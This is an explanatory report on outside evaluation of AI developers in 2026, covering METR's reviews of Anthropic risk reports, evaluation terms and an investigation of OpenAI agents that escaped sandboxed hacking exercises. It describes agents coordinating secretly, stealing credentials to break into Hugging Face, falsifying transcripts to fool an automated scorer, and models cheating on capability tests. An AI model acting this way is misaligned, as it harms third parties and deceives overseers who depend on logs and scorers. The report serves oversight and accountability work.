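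METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions to the public version. It considered how much was missing, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the company had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. But METR's conclusions relied on redacted information about differences in the models' abilities, so it asked Anthropic to summarise that information. The final report disclosed that METR had received an estimate but did not give the figure.

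METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It mainly objected that Opus 4 might misbehave almost by instinct, without any reasoning that a monitor could read. It also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised when it was being tested.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three and nine, after Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. The fixes improved the risk report, but they also meant that the public saw a milder review than Anthropic's original draft warranted.

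### Sabotage risk from a stronger model

Anthropic's framework requires a detailed argument about sabotage once a model can do enough AI research on its own. Anthropic (2026) judged that its next major model under review, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that threshold. But it said confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, so it wrote a sabotage risk report anyway.

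For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), Anthropic shared five passages that it had removed from the public version of its report and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It thought the public safety label should also have mentioned operational security, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. Still, it agreed that publishing the five passages would not have told the public much more about the risk.

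METR again accepted the overall conclusion of very low but not negligible risk, but it had two main objections. First, Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to recognise. Second, Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected there was more to find. Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 of the runs METR used to measure its abilities, compared with five for its predecessor, though METR had not tested the two models in quite the same way. METR said it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests.

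METR's second objection was that Anthropic had given little evidence about the limits of what the model could do. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not think would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

Private evidence sometimes made METR less worried. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power. After Anthropic explained the results and described further checks, METR downgraded a significant issue to a minor one, even though the scan had failed on 4% of the training environments.

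In another case, Anthropic told METR about flaws in a test of how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks without being noticed, and said the published score was probably too high. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to do this, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

Anthropic revised its report during this review too, and the changes resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. This time METR published a review of each version. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original version.

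### Can Opus 4.6 do research on its own?

In February 2026 Anthropic published a broader risk report on four kinds of catastrophe, and METR reviewed the section on automated research. The concern is that an AI system able to do research without people could suddenly speed up progress in a field. That could upset the balance of power between countries, or lead to catastrophe if the system had dangerous goals of its own. AI research is especially worrying because faster progress there could create many further risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the overall risk "very low" and described Opus 4.6 as far from able to fully automate research in key fields.

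METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this rating. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. It took this as evidence that the model could not automate AI research, and then used AI research as an early indicator for other dangerous fields. METR found weaknesses throughout this argument.

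### The staff survey

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

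At first, three of the employees had said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It found no reason in them to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but noted that employees might feel less free to give a worrying answer in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, so employees who had been too dismissive of the model got no similar prompt to reconsider.

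One of the five never directly answered the question again. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, but still counted them among those who thought the model fell short. METR said a more accurate summary would be that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered.

Even 15 clear answers would have provided little reassurance, because the lowest option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 0.1%, so Anthropic could not conclude from these answers that the risk was "very low". METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write in any percentage.

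The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title named the Anthropic safety level at stake, and its first line told employees that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR rated the wording and the small number of participants as minor issues. It recommended neutral language, a larger sample and a clear statement of how long each person had used the model.

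A more basic problem is that people may be bad at judging what AI does for their work. In one of METR's randomised trials, published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would overrate Opus 4.6, and the survey would be too alarming. But METR especially doubted that people who had not used a model much could estimate the most it might achieve with better tools, and that error could easily make the survey too reassuring.

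### Gaps in the wider argument

METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields, but Anthropic had given no explicit argument for this claim. Anthropic could have, for example, compared models with human experts in each field or asked specialists who had tried to automate their own work. METR did not investigate the claim deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

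Anthropic had also concentrated on full automation, although a model could be dangerous well before that point. METR thought AI progress could still speed up massively if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the overall direction of research. The focus on full automation is arguably the most serious flaw, because a better survey about replacing researchers would not fix it. METR suggested that Anthropic also track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on different parts of its research.

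### Why METR still agreed

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. The model had been public for months without any credible report that it had largely automated a dangerous field of science, and METR's own tests also suggested that it could not do so.

If METR had relied on Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It would have asked for much more information and, without good answers, might have rated some problems as critical, its most severe category. Anthropic had privately shared more about how employees used the model, the model's score on a general index of AI ability, and examples of its mistakes. METR found this evidence meaningful but insufficient without the outside evidence.

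The outside evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it could not help anyone decide whether a new model was safe to release or to use inside the company. When METR published its review on 8 May, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the company's February report nor METR's review covered.

### What Anthropic changed

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. In the original version, METR assessed the risk report as it stood. The updated version took account of two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make: stating that a participant had never directly answered the crucial question, and adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, since the survey had covered only modest ones.

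METR dropped one significant and one minor issue from the updated review as a result. It kept its other criticisms and its verdict that the evidence was inadequate. In its summary of the original review (2026), METR recommends that readers use the updated version.

Anthropic's response on the substance was therefore limited. Its corrections made its description of the survey more accurate but did not make the survey stronger evidence. Anthropic's public log of changes to its framework contains no reply to the review in entries up to 26 May.

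The log records that on 29 April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers the company selects. This is a modest protection against assessor shopping, since management can no longer choose a reviewer alone. But the trust did not request a review of the next report, in August, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He thought it should at least do so next time.

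### Four companies in one assessment

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, METR did its own risk assessment instead of reviewing a company's. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. This let METR examine the models companies were using internally without waiting for a public release.

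METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

A company could withdraw for any reason until it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have kept itself out of the public one. The public report names four companies, but readers cannot tell whether any others took part and withdrew.

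Companies could also remove or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it left out some interesting supporting details without saying where. It admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected these arrangements, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so the report does little to show which of the four is safest.

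In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that internal agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no agent that, outside artificial scenarios, had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

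METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It told its supporters that the wider access had let it put limits on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

### OpenAI's approval of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

A month later, METR worked under more restrictive terms. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

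This right mattered because METR's own measurements were inconclusive. METR had tried to measure Sol's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, so the result depended on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
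|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tests can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. It concluded from these that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI approved this reassuring conclusion, but it could have blocked an alarming one based on the same private scores.

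OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which Sol misbehaved inside the company. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported them, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If future models appear better behaved, METR may become more worried, since the models might have learned to avoid detection. METR said that ordinary pre-release tests could not settle whether they had, and that an assessor would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

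### Who could stop publication?

METR also had to submit all three reviews to Anthropic before publication because of a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic had a general right to veto the March and May reviews.

| METR's work | Company's power over publication | What changed as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Review by Anthropic, informally understood to cover only confidential information | Nothing |
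| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Redactions and a general veto | METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about training |
| Automated research review, May 2026 | Redactions and a general veto | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Approval of each company's own private information, and silent withdrawal before giving it | METR left out some supporting details |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June 2026 | Approval by OpenAI's communications and legal teams | No change to conclusions or tone |

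Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish its harshest review without redactions. A company can evidently tolerate a public statement that its safety argument is inadequate, at least when the assessor also agrees that the risk is very low. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have been as tolerant if METR had called a model dangerous, because METR didn't rate any issue as critical in the three reviews.

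Anthropic could veto publication of the March and May reviews, but it allowed METR to say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if one never appeared. Companies could withdraw silently from the Frontier Risk Report, although METR had more freedom over its final text. A company could easily combine the two approaches by announcing each assessment at the start, keeping the right to remove specific confidential information, and giving up any right to veto the report or conceal its own withdrawal. METR has said it wants to limit companies' control to redactions in future.

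## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. Unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic, which dealt with harm that AI systems might cause, this investigation followed actual harm.

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises, to measure how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without the internet. Some got online and began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal system. They found Hugging Face login details on the public internet and used them to break into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI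 says in its technical report that it found evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, after an alert about something else they had done. It told the public a day later.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on 26 August and sets out their findings and the terms on which they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR. Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist and worked under contract to METR.

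The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. They also could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

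OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That left out agents' use of similar message boards in May and their later break-in into more of OpenAI's own systems. Even within those dates, the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the system that held the earlier messages. OpenAI says in its report that it preserved the old system's storage, so some of that record may survive.

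METR had wanted a fuller investigation. Shortly before the inquiry began, it described one that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's fixes would work. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

The original plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises. In their drafts, the investigators kept pointing out gaps in the evidence, so OpenAI invited them back twice. The main evidence was a copy of the agents' message board and a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought.

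| Visit | Transcripts available | Main gap at the end of the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | The investigators were unsure how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts, and received the full message board only late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 | Most of the agents' activity in the attack was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little under 10% of activity on the message board was missing |

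The investigators discovered the second gap when they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

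At first, OpenAI had selected transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it instead searched for every ExploitGym agent that had used the main message board during the incident. When the investigators repeated their test on the larger set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and linked six more to a particular agent.

The extra visits changed the findings a great deal. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They then learned that it was part of the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others, and that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the two planned days would have missed both facts. OpenAI deserves credit for extending the visit, which it had no obligation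 to do, and for confirming that its first selection was badly incomplete.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many were several million tokens long. If the average were only two million, or very roughly 1.5 million words, one transcript would take about 100 hours to read, and three people working full time would need more than 20 years to read them all.

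The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, sorted what they found and wrote summaries. In six days they used about $400,000 of the credits that OpenAI supplied for the unpaid inquiry. Brundage and colleagues expect a basic audit of an entire frontier company to cost roughly the same amount. The agents' summaries alone came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts but did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

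GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all this work, and it was also one of the two models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on Sol, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. The investigators could not query the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the AI analysis was unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other mistakes remain, and think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of them.

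Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts it read. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too alarming, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

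The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have caught it. Sol had, after all, just cooperated with other agents in activity it had recognised as unwanted. Running Sol again would not correct a bias that affects its reading of every transcript. A model from a different company might make different mistakes, but OpenAI would first have to let it process confidential material.

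Some findings depend on Sol's judgement much more than others. The count of about 1,200 agents on the board is close to the 1,196 transcripts that a simple text search matched. The finding that about 700 of them joined the attack comes from Sol's classification of what each agent was doing. The findings about motive are weaker still, because Sol had to interpret the agents' reasoning and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully.

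The investigators defend their use of AI on practical grounds, writing that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without it. They also checked what they could. For example, the transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators estimated the times and asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. Their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

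### What the investigators found

The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the attack was much larger than people had believed.

The incident began with unsolvable exercises in ExploitGym, whose creators estimate that perhaps 30–40% of its target programs cannot be hacked in the way the exercise demands. Agents given such exercises looked for ways to cheat, came across the message board and started helping each other. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any exercise. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they spent the following days trying to deceive it. The investigators concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

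OpenAI was not running that check. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have submitted their improper answers and received full marks without attacking anyone.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher from a hijacked account, although it had found the login details that made the attack possible. Agents also gave up their own chances of success to help the group, sometimes under pressure from others. Sol's search found three to six agents that considered warning a human, but none that tried to.

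At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of what a command had done. The examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning suggested that they were trying to fool the automated scorer and seldom considered deceiving people.

### How OpenAI's account differed

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand, although OpenAI had read their drafts and drawn on their work.

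The two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents wanted information about the scorer, since they could already produce the answers. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the investigators as saying that nearly all the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had found their answers legitimately.

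The difference affects what a developer should fix, because better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them. But the evidence partly supports OpenAI's explanation. Sol examined 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest period and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

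The reports also seem to disagree about the falsified records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. Wijk and colleagues found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave them, and they think a scorer would probably have read the same kind of transcript. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs. The question is worth settling because developers depend on such records to notice misbehaviour.

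OpenAI's report is more revealing on the subjects that the outsiders could not investigate. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. By 5 July, OpenAI had found that agents had taken control of the internal system that held the message board. It made some repairs and restarted its hacking tests two days later. OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

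OpenAI also describes how training may have encouraged the behaviour. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate some software without seeing the original. Instead, it broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as one of the research model's training runs went on. The outsiders had not confirmed this account or most of the earlier warnings, so the public has only OpenAI's word for them. OpenAI may have left out other embarrassing facts, though it has little reason to invent the ones it reported.

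The investigators relied for some details of the attack on a technical account that Hugging Face had published on 29 July, which included code and data from its systems. OpenAI did not control this source, and it would not have existed if the agents had only broken into OpenAI.

### OpenAI's influence on the report

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it had the right to remove any other non-public information. Almost all the evidence was non-public, so this right could have covered most of the findings.

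The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it, which limits the damage that secret redactions could do. The text notes several redactions, including details of how OpenAI had trained and used the research model. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version. The investigators paraphrased the others, so readers have to trust their interpretation more.

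OpenAI also commented on several drafts between 2 and 24 August. In response, the investigators corrected errors and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Corrections from people who know the systems are useful, but changes in emphasis and tone can make a report milder without removing any facts. Readers who know only that such changes were made cannot tell whether they made this report milder.

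The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They write that these concerns "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

The assessors are acknowledging the bargaining problem that Kokotajlo described to NPR. The admission is to their credit, but it also means that their report may be somewhat gentler than one by people who never expected to need another invitation.

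### Was it worth doing?

Wijk and colleagues argue that it was valuable to bring in outsiders while OpenAI was still investigating. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them speak in some depth with nine of its researchers. They call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents.

Critics view the precedent less favourably. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, wrote in November that the inquiry was "not exactly a complete study". It cited the short visits and the reliance on AI, and quoted a post by Greenblatt, who had said that the AI agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Discussing OpenAI's later arrangements with assessors, it also argued that a truly independent investigation would not give the company the final say on much of what is investigated.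 Other critics have said that the report should not be called independent, and that OpenAI gained good publicity from an inquiry whose limits it had set.

The critics are right that the investigation's scope was too narrow. The investigators were not allowed to examine why OpenAI had restarted its tests after finding that agents had taken control of an internal system, which was probably the most important question for the public. But their report corrected OpenAI's account of the agents' motives and showed that agents had tampered with evidence. It left the public better informed, provided people do not mistake it for a judgement on OpenAI's conduct.

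### Comparison with accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft crashes in the United States without needing an invitation from the manufacturer. It is a federal agency, separate from the regulator, and it can inspect the wreckage, demand records and compel witnesses to testify. It decides what to investigate and writes its own conclusions.

The manufacturer still takes part in an NTSB investigation because its engineers know the aircraft best, but the NTSB controls the information. In June 2024 it punished Boeing by cutting off the company's access to the information investigators had gathered. Boeing had discussed with reporters the unfinished investigation of a panel that blew off a 737 MAX in flight. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was under investigation but still decided what the investigators could see and publish.

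| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The company invites the investigators | The agency, under powers set by law |
| Who sets the scope | Agreed with the company, which chose the dates | The agency |
| Access to evidence | What the company agrees to provide | Can compel records and testimony |
| Control over publication | The company can remove non-public information | The agency publishes its own findings |
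| What follows from a bad finding | The company decides | The agency makes recommendations, and the regulator decides whether to require changes |

The NTSB cannot order a company to change anything, and its final reports often take more than a year, whereas METR and Redwood published about six weeks after the attack. Even investigators with legal powers cannot recover evidence that nobody kept. In the 737 MAX case, Boeing could not find any record of the work its staff had done on the panel. AI developers may have similar gaps in their records. Some of OpenAI's transcripts were incomplete because its systems had reset during the tests. A law on AI incidents would therefore need to require developers to preserve records as well as hand them over.

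A public investigator for AI would struggle to hire enough specialists, just as the EU AI Office has struggled, but it could appoint people from METR or Redwood to do the technical work. They could then demand the May message boards and the records from after 13 July, with less reason to worry about whether OpenAI would invite them back.

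## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack could see OpenAI's records only when the company invited them. On 12 September 2026, less than three weeks after they published their report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a more permanent arrangement. He wanted developers to host embedded evaluators, third-party assessors whose staff work inside a company with access to its internal systems and people. Anthropic brought in a METR team in October, on terms fairly close to those Amodei had promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November but has so far given them much less access.

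### From pledge to contract

Amodei made the promise in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the main passage, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he says every frontier company should give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". This would let them check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend). They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished models. Amodei named METR as an example and said Anthropic would go ahead without waiting for its rivals.

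Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Amodei also wanted evaluators to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence", as Reuters reported.

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump has called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the signatories did not specify how the evaluations should work. A company could probably meet the evaluation commitment with a much shallower review than Amodei had described.

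In September, evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The evaluators asked for independent control over their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

By early October the promise that evaluators could publish freely was in doubt. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators working in their offices would take information to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the embedded teams, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from simultaneously working at another. By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators.

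Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators while they got to know its systems. OpenAI said that it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

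OpenAI's distinction matters less when nearly all the evidence is confidential. Reuters saw one existing contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under terms like these, an evaluator could be allowed to state a conclusion but not to explain it.

### Anthropic's three tiers

METR published its own proposals on 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see this information on the public's behalf and publish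 reasoned conclusions.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, as set out in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*:

- **Lowest:** evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Middle:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public.
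- **Highest:** evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

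METR is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture (their basic design). The first two exclusions are easy to defend. Excluding architecture is more debatable, because a developer could choose a design in which the model reasons more in internal numbers and less in readable text, making it much harder to monitor. METR would probably notice the effect when using the model but might not be able to find the cause.

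SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once this review is done.

In September, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Faculty's planned work includes evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses, and checking whether they behave as intended. At the time of the announcement, the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

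Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, which makes Faculty an awkward choice. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, is one of Anthropic's main business partners. In December 2025 the two companies set up a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, which Accenture helps its clients adopt. A damaging report from Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales, and Anthropic is also paying for Faculty's evaluations. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, which gives it more independence than a small assessor with one big client. But METR is in a much better position to criticise, because it takes no payment and sells nothing built on Claude.

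### Redaction without a veto

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can then tell readers that it removed information and whether it thinks the redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the information.

METR had not published a report from the embedded team by 23 November, judging by its *Updates*. A different METR study of Anthropic shows how much a developer can hide even without a veto. Anthropic arranged this study before Amodei's pledge, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish has said it is separate from the embedded programme.

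Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they were quite uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

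In this case Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has under the embedded agreement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that they depended on redacted material, and publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they protected.

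Readers therefore have to take a good deal on trust. METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but no outside expert can check.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and make the risks worse, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This argument is serious, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead of its competitors. A second assessor or a government body could read the unredacted evidence and check whether it supported METR's conclusions, without revealing anything to rivals.

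METR's freedom to publish its conclusions still has some value. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR used a private version of the risk report and other internal data, so outsiders could hardly have reached that view from public information.

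### OpenAI's four engagements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord. Each assessor has a separate project with its own terms.

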